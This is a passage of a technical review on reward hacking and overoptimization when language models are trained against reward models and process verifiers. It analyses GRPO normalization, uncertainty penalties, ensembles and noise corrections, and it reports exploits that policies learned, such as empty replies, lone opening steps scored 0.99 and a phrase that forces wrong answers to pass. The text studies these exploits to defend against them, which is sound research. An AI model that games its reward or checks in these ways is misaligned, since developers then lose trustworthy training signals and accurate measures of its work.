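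Normalization can also undo much of a penalty even when it falls on the right response. Suppose seven honest attempts score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40, 0.45 and 0.50, and an eighth response exploits the verifier and scores 0.99. An uncertainty penalty lowers the eighth score to 0.60 and leaves the others unchanged. Its lead over the average honest attempt falls by two thirds, from 0.59 to 0.20. But its GRPO advantage falls only from 2.54 to 2.02, because lowering the outlier also lowers the standard deviation. The update pushes down the exploit's probability only if the penalty lowers its reward below the group mean.

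### Protection against uniform inflation

Agrawal and colleagues present the same invariance as a safeguard. When every response fails the outcome check, VeriGate falls back on normalized sums of step scores. By Proposition 3.1 in their paper, if every sum $c_{i,j}$ becomes $ac_{i,j}+b$, with the same $a>0$ and $b$ throughout the group, then no advantage changes. The policy therefore gains nothing from a writing habit that inflates all the sums equally.

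This protection doesn't start until an exploit has spread to the whole group, because the inflation isn't uniform before then. An exploit usually appears first in one or two responses, raising their sums above the others and giving them a large advantage. Once every response uses it, the update stops rewarding further inflation of the same kind but doesn't push the policy back toward honest reasoning. If the verifier is equally uncertain about all these responses, an uncertainty penalty cancels too, with or without division by the standard deviation.

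The proposition also concerns the sums, not the step scores. If every step score rises by $\delta$, the sum at a step with $m$ steps left, including that one, rises by $m\delta$. Suppose a two-step solution scores 0.80 on each step and a four-step solution scores 0.35 on each. Their first steps have sums of 1.60 and 1.40 and advantages of 1.46 and 0.99. If the verifier overrates every step by another 0.15, the sums become 1.90 and 2.00 and the advantages become 1.10 and 1.28, which puts the longer, worse solution ahead.

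For the same reason, subtracting the same amount from every step score penalizes long solutions more than short ones. The process version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* avoids this by normalizing the step scores before summing them, which cancels any equal change to all of them.

Agrawal and colleagues contrast their method with rewards that combine all step scores into one number, such as a product, which an inflated verifier can raise. That contrast applies to the reward being maximized, but in a GRPO update, normalization removes a uniform rise in the products too. Their experiments suggest that normalization offers limited protection, since without the gate, the same normalized sums gave lower average accuracy than the outcome check alone.

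### Down-weighting an untrusted reward

A developer who trusts the outcome check more than the process verifier might add the two with unequal weights. *Multi-Reward Hacking* shows how GRPO can defeat this. Its experiments use whole-answer rewards, with a second reward that a program can check:

$$r=w_1c+w_2s,$$

where $c$ is 1 if the answer is right and $s$ is 1 if the response meets the second criterion. If no answer in the group is right, every reward is either 0 or $w_2$. When $K$ of the $n$ responses meet the second criterion, each of them has an advantage of

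$$\sqrt{\frac{n-K}{K}},$$

which does not contain $w_2$. A single such response among eight gets 2.65 whether its weight is 0.5 or 0.001. Groups without a right answer are most common on hard problems.

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The second reward went either to responses shorter than 200 tokens or to responses with a negative final answer. Only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. The table shows the percentage of held-out problems that the policy solved at least once in four attempts.

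| Reward and update | Short, 1.7B | Short, 4B | Negative, 1.7B | Negative, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome check only, GRPO | 48.1 | 63.4 | 48.1 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights, GRPO | 13.8 | 22.0 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1, GRPO | 20.2 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 61.6 |
| Equal weights, Dr. GRPO | 17.4 | 21.2 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Second reward for right answers only, GRPO | 45.3 | 58.1 | 49.4 | 63.2 |

A weight of 0.1 prevented the collapse in only one of the four settings. With the reward for short responses, the larger model ended up writing bare answers of nine tokens. On the smaller model, Li and colleagues tried several weights between 0.1 and 0.5 for negative answers. Lower weights delayed the shift, but by the end of every run nearly all final answers were negative.

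The same algebra applies to step scores from a process verifier, which take many values instead of two. If every response in a group fails the outcome check, the weight multiplies every remaining reward, so normalization cancels it. The weight limits the verifier's influence only on problems where the outcome check already separates good responses from bad ones. VeriGate deliberately relies on the process verifier when every response fails, but a developer who picks a small weight probably doesn't intend to.

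The last row of the table uses the remedy that Li and colleagues propose. With a weight $\lambda>0$, the reward is

$$r=\frac{c\,(1+\lambda s)}{1+\lambda},$$

so the second criterion counts only when the answer is right. This is close to multiplying the step scores by the outcome check, as in *PAPO*. It has the same cost, because the step scores can no longer teach the policy anything about problems it never solves.

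The developer can also apply the weight after normalization, by normalizing the outcome rewards and the step scores separately, multiplying the step-score advantages by 0.1 and adding the two sets of advantages. A lone high-scoring response among eight failures then gets an advantage of 0.265 instead of 2.65. With equal weights, separate normalization led to collapse in all four settings of *Multi-Reward Hacking*, so it is not enough on its own. A small weight would slow down an exploit on unsolved problems, but the outcome check gives no opposing signal there, so the small updates could still add up.

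### Shrinking the advantage of uncertain responses

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also changes the advantage, shrinking it toward zero for each response whose reward is uncertain. The reward model scores whole answers. It predicts evenly spaced quantiles of each answer's reward and uses the median as the reward.

The uncertainty comes from conformal prediction, which uses held-out labeled examples to set the width of a prediction interval. For each held-out answer, the method counts how many neighboring gaps between quantiles are needed to cover the true score. It then chooses a number of gaps that covers the true score for about 90% of these answers. For a new answer, the interval is the narrowest run of that many gaps.

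The method treats the width $\varphi_i$ of this interval as measurement noise:

$$\sigma_{\text{noise},i}=\frac{\varphi_i}{z},$$

where $z=1.645$ for 90% intervals. (If the noise is normally distributed, a 90% interval spans $2z$ standard deviations, so this formula makes the noise twice as large as it should be.) Next, it subtracts the average noise variance from the variance $\sigma^2$ of the group's rewards:

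$$\sigma_{\text{signal}}^2=\max\left(0,\;\sigma^2-\overline{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\right)+\zeta,$$

with a small constant $\zeta$ for stability. The advantage is

$$\tilde A_i=w_i\,\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_{\text{signal}}},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{1+\left(\sigma_{\text{noise},i}/\sigma_{\text{signal}}\right)^2}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is close to 1 for a precise reward and close to 0 for a very noisy one.

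This formula works well for a group with rewards 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.52. If each reward has noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the noise variance is 0.0025, far more than the group's total variance of 0.000075. With $\zeta=10^{-6}$, the advantage of the response with reward 0.52 falls from 1.73 to about 0.006.

Uniform uncertainty no longer cancels out either. When all intervals are equally wide, the formula gives the GRPO advantage multiplied by $\sigma_{\text{signal}}/\sigma$, if we leave out $\zeta$ and the noise variance is below the total. If noise accounts for three quarters of the variance, every advantage in the group is halved. Pan and colleagues are therefore not quite right that the formula reduces to standard GRPO in this case.

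An example in the paper shows that one very uncertain answer can nearly erase the whole group's advantages. Four answers to a request for a brief tip have a mean reward of 9. A good answer gets 8 and a long, repetitive one gets 20, so their GRPO advantages are −0.15 and 1.66. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 for the repetitive answer and 1 for the others, the repetitive answer's advantage drops to about 0.40, but the good answer's becomes −0.22. The good answer's advantage is more negative because the unreliable reward of 20 still counts fully in the mean and the divisor is smaller. If the standard deviation of the repetitive answer's noise rises to 14, the average noise variance exceeds the total variance, and all four advantages shrink almost to zero.

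Unlike a lower confidence bound, this method never changes the sign of an advantage. An unusual but sound approach with an above-average score still gets a positive update, but a smaller one. But it also shrinks negative advantages, which gives the policy the same incentive to write unclear steps as neutral abstention does.

Pan and colleagues did not test the formula in policy training, although the abstract reports less reward hacking. They used three datasets of rated answers to test how well the interval widths identify reliable predictions. For each method, they kept the half of the test answers with the lowest uncertainty and measured $R^2$, the share of the variance in true scores that the predictions explain.

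| Dataset | Random half | Best competing method | Conformal intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.357 | 0.527 | 0.543 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.563 | 0.770 | 0.794 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.850 | 0.955 | 0.985 |

The conformal intervals did best on all three, by 0.016 to 0.030. But their coverage guarantee depends on the test answers resembling the calibration answers, as they did here. A policy in training moves away from the calibration data, and the intervals don't necessarily widen when it does.

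The method could be adapted to step scores with few new components. Park and colleagues' verifier already predicts the 10% and 90% quantiles of a step's success rate, and the distance between them could serve as $\varphi_i$, with $z$ adjusted for an 80% interval.

### Correcting for estimated error rates

Noise correction addresses the opposite concern, that verifier errors make updates too small. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, consider outcome rewards of 0 or 1 that are sometimes wrong. With $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ again the rates of false passes and false rejections, and $J=1-\rho^+-\rho^-$, they replace the observed reward $\tilde r$ with

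$$\hat r=\frac{\tilde r-\rho^+}{J}.$$

If $\rho^+=0.2$ and $\rho^-=0.3$, a pass gets a corrected reward of 1.6 and a fail gets −0.4. The corrected reward then averages 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones.

Because this correction only shifts and rescales the rewards, GRPO cancels it. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also change the divisor. They estimate the variance that the group's true rewards would have by subtracting the variance that the errors add:

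$$Z=\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)-\frac{\bar r\,\rho^-(1-\rho^-)+(1-\bar r)\,\rho^+(1-\rho^+)}{J^2},$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean corrected reward. They then divide by $\sqrt Z$, or by $\sqrt\epsilon$ for a small positive $\epsilon$ if $Z$ is smaller than that.

This can produce very large updates. Suppose one of eight answers passes, with the same error rates as before. Then $\operatorname{Var}(\hat r)=0.50$ and the term to subtract is 0.61, so $Z$ is negative. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the passing answer gets an advantage of 17.5, compared with 2.65 under GRPO. Yet if all eight answers were wrong, 1.6 of them would pass on average, so this pass may well be false.

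Dr. GRPO does not divide by the standard deviation, so the correction simply multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, and updates get larger as the reward model gets less accurate. El Mansouri and colleagues use one pair of rates for all problems, so the multiplier is constant and acts like a larger weight on the reward relative to the KL penalty.

They tested the method on GSM8K's grade-school problems, using two existing reward models that score whole answers. To estimate the error rates, they set aside 20% of the training problems and made half of the correct answers wrong by changing numbers. With Dr. GRPO, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by 2.3 points with either reward model, and Llama-3.2-1B's by 4.5 and 6.7 points. The next table gives percent accuracy for Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO.

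| Reward model | No correction | Corrected reward only | Corrected reward and divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM | 76.47 | 72.82 | 79.12 |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 72.37 | 73.13 | 75.18 |

The first two columns should be equal, because GRPO cancels a correction applied only to the reward. They differ by 3.65 and 0.76 points, presumably because of variation between runs or a detail of the implementation. The full correction gained 2.65 and 2.81 points over no correction, so these gains could be partly or wholly noise.

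The correction also depends on strong assumptions. Every answer must be either right or wrong, so continuous scores must first be made binary with a threshold. The probability of an error can depend on whether the answer is right, but not on anything else in the response. The error rates must also stay constant during training, because El Mansouri and colleagues estimate them only once, before it begins.

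A policy that exploits its verifier breaks these assumptions. Suppose 2% of wrong answers initially contain a phrase that always makes them pass, and 10% of the other wrong answers pass. Then $\rho^+$ is 0.118, and if $\rho^-$ is 0.10, $J$ is 0.782. Before correction, wrong answers with the phrase get an average reward 0.90 higher than other wrong answers. Correction widens this gap to 1.15, so training with Dr. GRPO reinforces the phrase more strongly. As the policy uses the phrase more often, $\rho^+$ rises toward 1 and the original estimate becomes useless. Estimating the rates again would reveal the change but would not fix it, because the correction gives every pass the same reward, whether or not the response contains the phrase.

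Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, use the same corrected reward for outcome checks. They pass it directly to the update so that group normalization can't cancel it. They also propose a forward correction, which needs only $\rho^-$ and replaces the advantage with $\rho^-$ for a pass and $\rho^- - 1$ for a fail. If $\rho^-$ is 0.2, for example, these values are 0.2 and −0.8.

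These two values are the observed reward minus a constant baseline of $1-\rho^-$. Since a constant baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, the forward correction points in the right direction on average even if the estimate of $\rho^-$ is wrong, provided the errors depend only on whether the answer is right. This probably explains why accuracy hardly changed when Cai and colleagues gave the method wrong estimates between 0.1 and 0.3. The method's advantage over ordinary GRPO may therefore come more from skipping the normalization than from knowing the error rate.

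Cai and colleagues also tested errors that depend on the response. The simulated check rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in riskier ones, such as decimals. On six mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 20.3% before training, 17.6% after ordinary GRPO and 31.9% with the forward correction. However, the false-pass rate was 20% for every format, so the experiment did not include the kind of error that a policy learns to exploit, where some formats make a wrong answer more likely to pass.

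### Updates without the standard deviation

The simplest fix is to skip dividing by the standard deviation, as Dr. GRPO and leave-one-out do. A gap of 0.02 between rewards then produces an advantage of about 0.02, and a weight of 0.1 on step scores still reduces their effect when every answer fails. In the earlier group of seven honest attempts and one exploit, the penalty lowers the exploit's leave-one-out advantage from 0.59 to 0.20, whereas with the division it lowers the advantage only from 2.54 to 2.02.

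But the exploit's advantage is still positive, so the policy keeps learning it, though more slowly. The equal-weight Dr. GRPO runs in *Multi-Reward Hacking* ended about as badly as the GRPO runs. The paper reports no Dr. GRPO runs with a smaller weight on the second reward, but it analyzes this case in a simplified model. There, a policy can attempt the main task, which succeeds with some fixed probability, take a shortcut that always earns the second reward and never the first, or do neither and earn nothing. The table gives the largest weight on the second reward, relative to the first, at which training in groups of eight still leads the policy to the main task.

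| Success rate on the main task | Without division | GRPO, starting mostly with the main task | GRPO, starting mostly with the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.21 | 0 |

(A value of 0 means that the shortcut won at every weight tested, down to 0.001.)

Without division, the limit on the weight equals the success rate, because the policy moves toward whichever option has the higher expected reward. With GRPO, the limit is higher on easy problems and lower on hard ones, where the result also depends on where the policy starts. If the policy never succeeds at the main task, no positive weight is safe with either update. However, leaving out the division makes the push toward the shortcut proportional to the weight.

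Dropping the division also makes rare successes on hard problems count for less relative to other problems. When one answer in eight is right, GRPO gives it an advantage of 2.65 and leave-one-out gives it 1. If the reward comes from a reliable outcome check, the larger update may be worth keeping. A developer can do so by normalizing the outcome rewards and leaving the step scores on their original scale.

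The optimizer can also undo some of the penalty's effect. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides the gradient by a running average of its recent size. If a penalty shrinks the gradient by the same factor throughout training, Adam cancels most of the reduction. Smaller advantages then have a lasting effect mainly by giving problems with unreliable scores less weight in a batch than problems with reliable ones.

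## How far caution delays overoptimization

If a penalty shrinks an exploit's advantage without reversing it, the policy still learns the exploit, only more slowly. In experiments with whole-answer reward models, cautious rewards slowed this learning, raised the true performance that policies reached, and reduced the later decline. For step scores, the clearest evidence of a delay comes from changing the verifier rather than penalizing its uncertainty.

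### Four kinds of delay

A cautious reward could delay the peak in true performance to a later update, raise the peak, reduce the fall after it, or move the same peak farther from the starting policy. Which of these matters depends on whether the developer can measure true performance. With a reliable test set, the developer can save checkpoints and keep the best one, so only a higher peak improves the final policy. Without one, the developer has to guess when to stop, and a later peak or a smaller fall makes a bad guess less harmful.

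A later peak may only mean that training was slower. When Gao and colleagues trained without a KL penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so its square root $d$ grew roughly linearly. Halving the rate at which $d$ grows would then double the number of updates before the peak without changing the peak's height. Suppose an ordinary run peaks at 50% accuracy after 200 updates and falls to 46% by update 400. A half-speed run would peak at 50% at update 400. Comparing the two runs at update 400 would favor the slow one by four percentage points, even though the ordinary run reached the same accuracy 200 updates earlier.

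Plotting true performance against $d$ removes this illusion, but only when comparing runs that use the same training method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N selection for a similar amount of optimization.

### The curve and its peak

Gao and colleagues fitted the curve $R(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$ for reinforcement learning. It peaks at $d^*=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, where the true reward is $\beta d^*$. Because $\beta$ is in the exponent, a modest fall in $\beta$ moves the peak to a much larger $d$. The next table uses invented values, with $\alpha=0.3$.

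| $\beta$ | Distance $d^*$ at the peak | KL divergence at the peak | True reward at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 7.4 | 55 | 0.74 |
| 0.09 | 10.3 | 106 | 0.93 |
| 0.08 | 15.6 | 245 | 1.25 |

Lowering $\beta$ by 10%, from 0.10 to 0.09, moves the peak 40% farther out and raises it by 26%. A larger reward model has this kind of effect. Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every reward model size, while $\beta$ changed smoothly with size.

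All these curves have the same shape. At $x$ times the peak distance, the true reward is $x(1-\log x)$ times its peak value, whatever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are. At twice the peak distance, 61% of the gain is left, and at 2.72 times the distance, the true reward is back to its starting value. If the formula holds, a cautious reward can delay this decline but can't prevent it.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty made the true reward level off earlier but did not change the true reward at any given KL distance from the initial policy. They compare this effect to early stopping and warn that the result may depend on the training settings.

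The formula also fits some methods that train on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true performance, and the formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

Best-of-N selection follows a different curve, $R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d)$, which peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. A 10% fall in $\beta$ moves this peak only 11% farther out. Even if a cautious score lowered $\beta$ equally in both settings, the delay measured in selection would not predict the delay in training.

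Overoptimization of step scores may not follow a smooth curve. Several of the runs described earlier, such as the one in *PAPO*, collapsed suddenly, so a developer who waits for accuracy to level off before stopping might get little warning.

### A ceiling set by the data

No form of caution can extract more information from the verifier's training data than the data contain. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* derives a limit of this kind for whole answers. In its model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses, and a fraction $p$ of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. If the policy's KL divergence from its starting point is at most $K$, its average gain in true reward is at most

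$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The second term comes from counting responses. The comparisons cover at most $2M$, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. Nothing is known about any other response, so choosing one brings no gain on average. The policy can therefore do no better than picking the best of about $2pM$ random draws.

With $pM=1{,}000$, the limit is about 3.9 standard deviations. A hundred times as much data raises it to only 4.9. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving farther from the starting policy no longer raises the limit.

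The proof does not depend on how the developer turns comparisons into rewards, so the limit also applies to cautious rewards. They can bring a policy closer to the ceiling but cannot raise it. The theoretical model is pessimistic in one respect. It treats rewards as independent, so a comparison gives no information about similar responses, whereas real reward models generalize. Still, the predicted dependence on $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely matched experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Those experiments used best-of-N selection and a reweighting of the policy's samples, not gradient updates.

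### Ensembles tested against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether penalizing uncertainty delays overoptimization. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, with rewards for whole answers. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, served as the gold standard and labeled pairs of answers to 46,000 prompts. Proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters learned from those labels. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters.

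Each ensemble had five proxies trained on the same data with different random seeds. Because people often disagree about which answer is better, the researchers reversed 25% of the labels in one version of the experiment. They compared a single proxy with three ways of combining the ensemble's scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

The best-of-N experiments sampled up to 12,500 answers per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. With 44-million-parameter proxy reward models, ensembles reached a final gold reward about 30% higher than single proxies when the labels were clean and about 75% higher when they were noisy. Selecting answers by the ensemble's minimum score or by its variance-penalized score showed no overoptimization in this range, but selecting by the mean score did lead to overoptimization when the labels were noisy.

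Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning with PPO. Without a KL penalty, taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalizing its variance reduced overoptimization over 3,000 training steps but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2 and then performed much worse. In a longer test with noisy labels and the small KL penalty, the ensembles were still stable after 10,000 steps.

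The researchers also compared the final answers under each ensemble reward with those under single proxies. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which the gold model preferred the ensemble's answer, with 25% label noise.

| Reward | Best-of-N, 7M proxies | Best-of-N, 1.3B proxies | PPO, 7M proxies | PPO, 1.3B proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.7 | 72.3 | 50.8 | 56.2 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 61.3 | 73.8 | 59.0 | 63.1 |

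A 50% win rate would be a tie. With the large proxies, averaging alone accounted for nearly all of the gain in best-of-N selection but only about half of the gain in PPO. With the small proxies, averaging barely beat a single proxy in PPO, and the penalty for disagreement produced almost all of the gain. The PPO figures vary by more than three points depending on which single proxy is used for comparison, but the pattern suggests that penalizing disagreement matters more in training than in selection.

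Measurements of disagreement during PPO support this. With noisy labels, the variance among the five proxies grew to about 2.5 times its starting value when the policy maximized their mean, but rose by only about 20% with a variance penalty of $\lambda=0.1$. The penalty kept the policy among answers on which the proxies agreed, and these were mostly better answers according to the gold reward.

However, the labels in this experiment were reversed at random, so the errors did not systematically favor lists, length or confident phrasing. The proxies were therefore less likely to learn a shared bias from their labels than they would be with real human preferences.

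Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data for two of their three tasks and reached the more negative conclusion that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Every ensemble member gave high rewards to the longer summaries and formulaic lists described earlier. Their procedure was also more demanding, because they trained a separate policy to near convergence for each strength of KL penalty, while Coste and colleagues measured the reward and the distance during a run.

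The amount of overoptimization measured depended on the judge. The main judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble. When the judge was PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model that had not seen those preferences, win rates fell more clearly as the policies moved away from their starting point. A judge that shares the verifier's errors makes any delay in overoptimization look longer than it is.

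### Evidence from step scores

The experiments on cautious step scores described earlier do not measure whether caution delays overoptimization. The BetaPRM and BayesianPRM experiments used fixed policies, and the *CAPO* results give only each policy's best performance, which would not show a later decline.

The best evidence on how long training can last comes from Gadetsky and colleagues, who changed the verifier and kept PURE's minimum rule. They trained their verifier without labels, using the judgments of a general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. This model reads a solution and gives the probability that each step deserves a "+" (correct) or a "−" (wrong). The method scores each possible location of the first error by multiplying the probabilities of a "+" for all earlier steps by the probability of a "−" for the step in question. If three steps have "+" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8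 and 0.3, a first error at step 3 scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504, and a solution without errors scores 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.216.

The method evaluates about 13 solutions together, so the marks on earlier solutions serve as examples for later ones. Gadetsky and colleagues then trained the verifier to propose error positions that the model rated as plausible, with a bonus for not becoming certain too early. They used no human step labels or correct answers.

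They compared it with a verifier trained on human labels in policy training runs of 532 updates with three random seeds. The next table gives average accuracy, in percent, on three mathematics benchmarks. A dagger means at least one run ended in exploitation, so the figure comes from the last checkpoint before that happened. The combined columns add an outcome check on 10% of the problems.

| Policy | Outcome check only | Labeled verifier | Labeled + check | Unlabeled verifier | Unlabeled + check |
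|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | failed early | 47.2† | 48.6† | 48.2† |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | failed early | failed early | 54.3 | 54.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 45.8† | 46.5† | 47.3 | 47.2 |

On the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the labeled verifier had raised accuracy to 45.8% before the policy began to exploit it, while the unlabeled verifier finished at 47.3%. The difference is modest, and the unlabeled verifier's main advantage was that training did not collapse within 532 updates. On Qwen2.5-7B, it only delayed the failure from around update 30 to around update 100.

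The kind of exploit also changed. With the labeled verifier, policies ended up writing empty or nearly empty responses. With the unlabeled one, Qwen2.5-7B wrote a single correct opening step and stopped. When asked to solve $|2n-7|=3$ for $n$, it split the equation into two cases, solved neither, and received a reward of 0.99. An uncertainty penalty would hardly lower that reward, as with the empty sentence.

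To find the cause, Gadetsky and colleagues trained a third verifier with ordinary supervision on step labels produced by the unlabeled verifier. The empty responses did not return, but the policy learned to put a complete solution into one long step. The pattern of labels therefore seems to matter more than the training method, although the experiment doesn't show which feature of the labels prevents empty responses.

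Ordinary accuracy tests would not have predicted the difference. The unlabeled verifier was no better at choosing among finished answers, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be worse at locating errors than the best supervised verifiers. Similarly, in Coste and colleagues' work on whole-answer reward models, the proxy with the highest validation loss did not overoptimize.

### Discounting rewards in grid worlds

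*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* does penalize uncertainty during training, but its agents are not language models. In its simplest task, an agent moves through a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. Some squares are traps that pay a visible reward of 4 but count against the true objective. The agent chooses its moves by the score

$$J=\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(a\sigma_m+b\sigma_h)}.$$

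Here $\mu$ is the average value that five estimators give a move, $\sigma_m$ is their disagreement, and $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among three simulated human annotators. The experiments use $\lambda=2$ and $a=b=0.5$, so a move with $\mu=4$ and $\sigma_m=\sigma_h=1$ gets a score of 4/3.

An ordinary agent ended with an average of 16.2 trap visits. Measuring both uncertainties without using them in the score reduced this only to 13.5. Visits fell to 4 when the score was discounted by the estimators' disagreement, to 9 when it was discounted by the annotators' disagreement, and to nearly zero when both were used.

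This result is less encouraging than it looks because one simulated annotator was much noisier at the traps than elsewhere, which gave the agent an uncertainty signal that marked the exploits. The experiment shows that an agent can use such a signal, but an overconfident process verifier may not provide one. The agent's true return also remained negative (−4.0, up from −19.8). Its visible return was 9.1, so the gap between the two was 13.1, not the 3.2 reported in the paper.

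One advantage of division over subtracting a penalty is that it can't make a positive score negative. But dividing a negative reward raises it. Under Clip, if the discount halved a step's reward of −0.4, the reward would rise to −0.2, so the policy would gain by writing unclear steps.

### Caution in an earlier stage of training

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) report in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more conservative initial training led to more reward hacking later, which seems to contradict the case for caution. They trained Qwen3-14B on preference pairs with three strengths of a parameter that keeps the policy near a reference model, then trained each policy further against the average of three whole-answer reward models. They used accuracy on GSM8K as the measure of true performance.

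The measure of hacking divides the reward and the accuracy by their starting values, subtracts the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio, and adds up the difference wherever it is positive. The total was 31.1 in the least conservative setting, 43.0 in the middle one and 145.8 in the most conservative.

Three settings are too few to establish a trend. If the order were random, the totals would rise like this one time in six, so the paper's claim of statistical significance does not hold. The underlying curves are also erratic. The difference was negative for most of training and fell as low as −3 million in the least conservative setting, which suggests that dividing by a starting value near zero made the results unstable.

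The proposed explanation is no better supported. Sahoo and colleagues argue that conservative training makes the policy's outputs less varied, but their proof shows the opposite of the proposition it is meant to support, and the measured variety was almost the same in all three settings.

The experiment doesn't test an uncertainty penalty either, because the later training maximized the reward models' average score and ignored their disagreement. That training also used a KL penalty that grew with the same parameter, so the three runs differed in both stages. The results don't show whether early conservatism causes later hacking, and they aren't evidence against lowering uncertain rewards.

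### Why caution may only buy time

In a simple model, a penalty that shrinks an exploit's lead in reward over an honest attempt delays the exploit, but preventing it from taking over requires reducing that lead to zero or below. Suppose each update multiplies the odds of an exploit by $e^{\eta g}$, where $g$ is the lead and $\eta$ is the step size. If the odds start at 1 to 1,000, the exploit becomes as common as honest attempts after $\log(1000)/(\eta g)$ updates. With $\eta=0.1$ and a lead of 0.40, that takes about 173 updates. A penalty that cuts the lead to 0.10 delays it to about 691 updates.

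A KL penalty changes the outcome because training then settles at a balance between reward and distance from the starting policy. With a KL weight of $w$, the exploit's final odds are its starting odds times $e^{g/w}$. This table shows the exploit's final share of responses.

| Lead $g$ | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 75% | 0.7% |
| 0.10 | 0.7% | 0.2% |

The large KL weight stops the exploit without any uncertainty penalty, but it also holds back honest improvement. A better method with a lead of 0.20 has its odds multiplied by 55 at the small weight and by only 2.7 at the large one. Reducing the exploit's lead and adding a small KL weight gives the same protection at a much lower cost, provided that the penalty spares the better method. This may be why Coste and colleagues needed both. (Dividing by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, would restore part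 of the lead.)

Caution delays the exploit in this model, but it can hasten an exploit that relies on an error all verifiers share. Suppose every verifier gives an exploit 0.95, while an honest attempt averages 0.60. The verifiers disagree somewhat about the honest attempt, so an uncertainty penalty lowers its score to 0.50. They agree about the exploit, so its score stays the same. The exploit's lead grows from 0.35 to 0.45, and it takes over after about 154 updates instead of 197.

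The policy can also exploit errors in the uncertainty estimate. Suppose 1,000 kinds of wrong step all score 0.90, and their estimated uncertainties have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. With $\lambda=2$, their average cautious score is 0.30, well below a sound step's 0.55. But if the estimates are normally distributed, the lowest is about 0.14, which gives that wrong step a cautious score of about 0.62. The policy has to find only one such step, which it can then repeat on every problem. Because a cautious reward is still a fixed function of the text, a policy that trains on it long enough will tend to find text that it scores too high.

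New labels can correct errors that would persist in a frozen verifier. Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles help as much when developers regularly retrain the reward models on fresh data. For process verifiers, new labels would probably help most on steps that the current policy generates often and every verifier scores high, since an uncertainty penalty doesn't lower scores when the verifiers agree.

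Developers can also use uncertainty to decide when to stop training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) applies it to whole answers, both this way and as a penalty. The method measures how far each answer's internal representation in the reward model is from those of the starting policy's answers, relative to how much those answers normally vary. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model were outliers by this measure. The method penalizes large distances during training. It also tracks the share of answers whose distance would be exceeded less than 1% of the time under the starting policy, and a rising share is a signal to stop.

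Such an alarm might catch an empty reply that step-level uncertainty misses if it were applied to whole responses, because "Let's solve this step by step" is an ordinary first step but a very unusual complete answer. However, a policy that learns a much better way to solve problems would also move away from its starting answers, so the developer would still need some trusted labels to tell improvement from exploitation.
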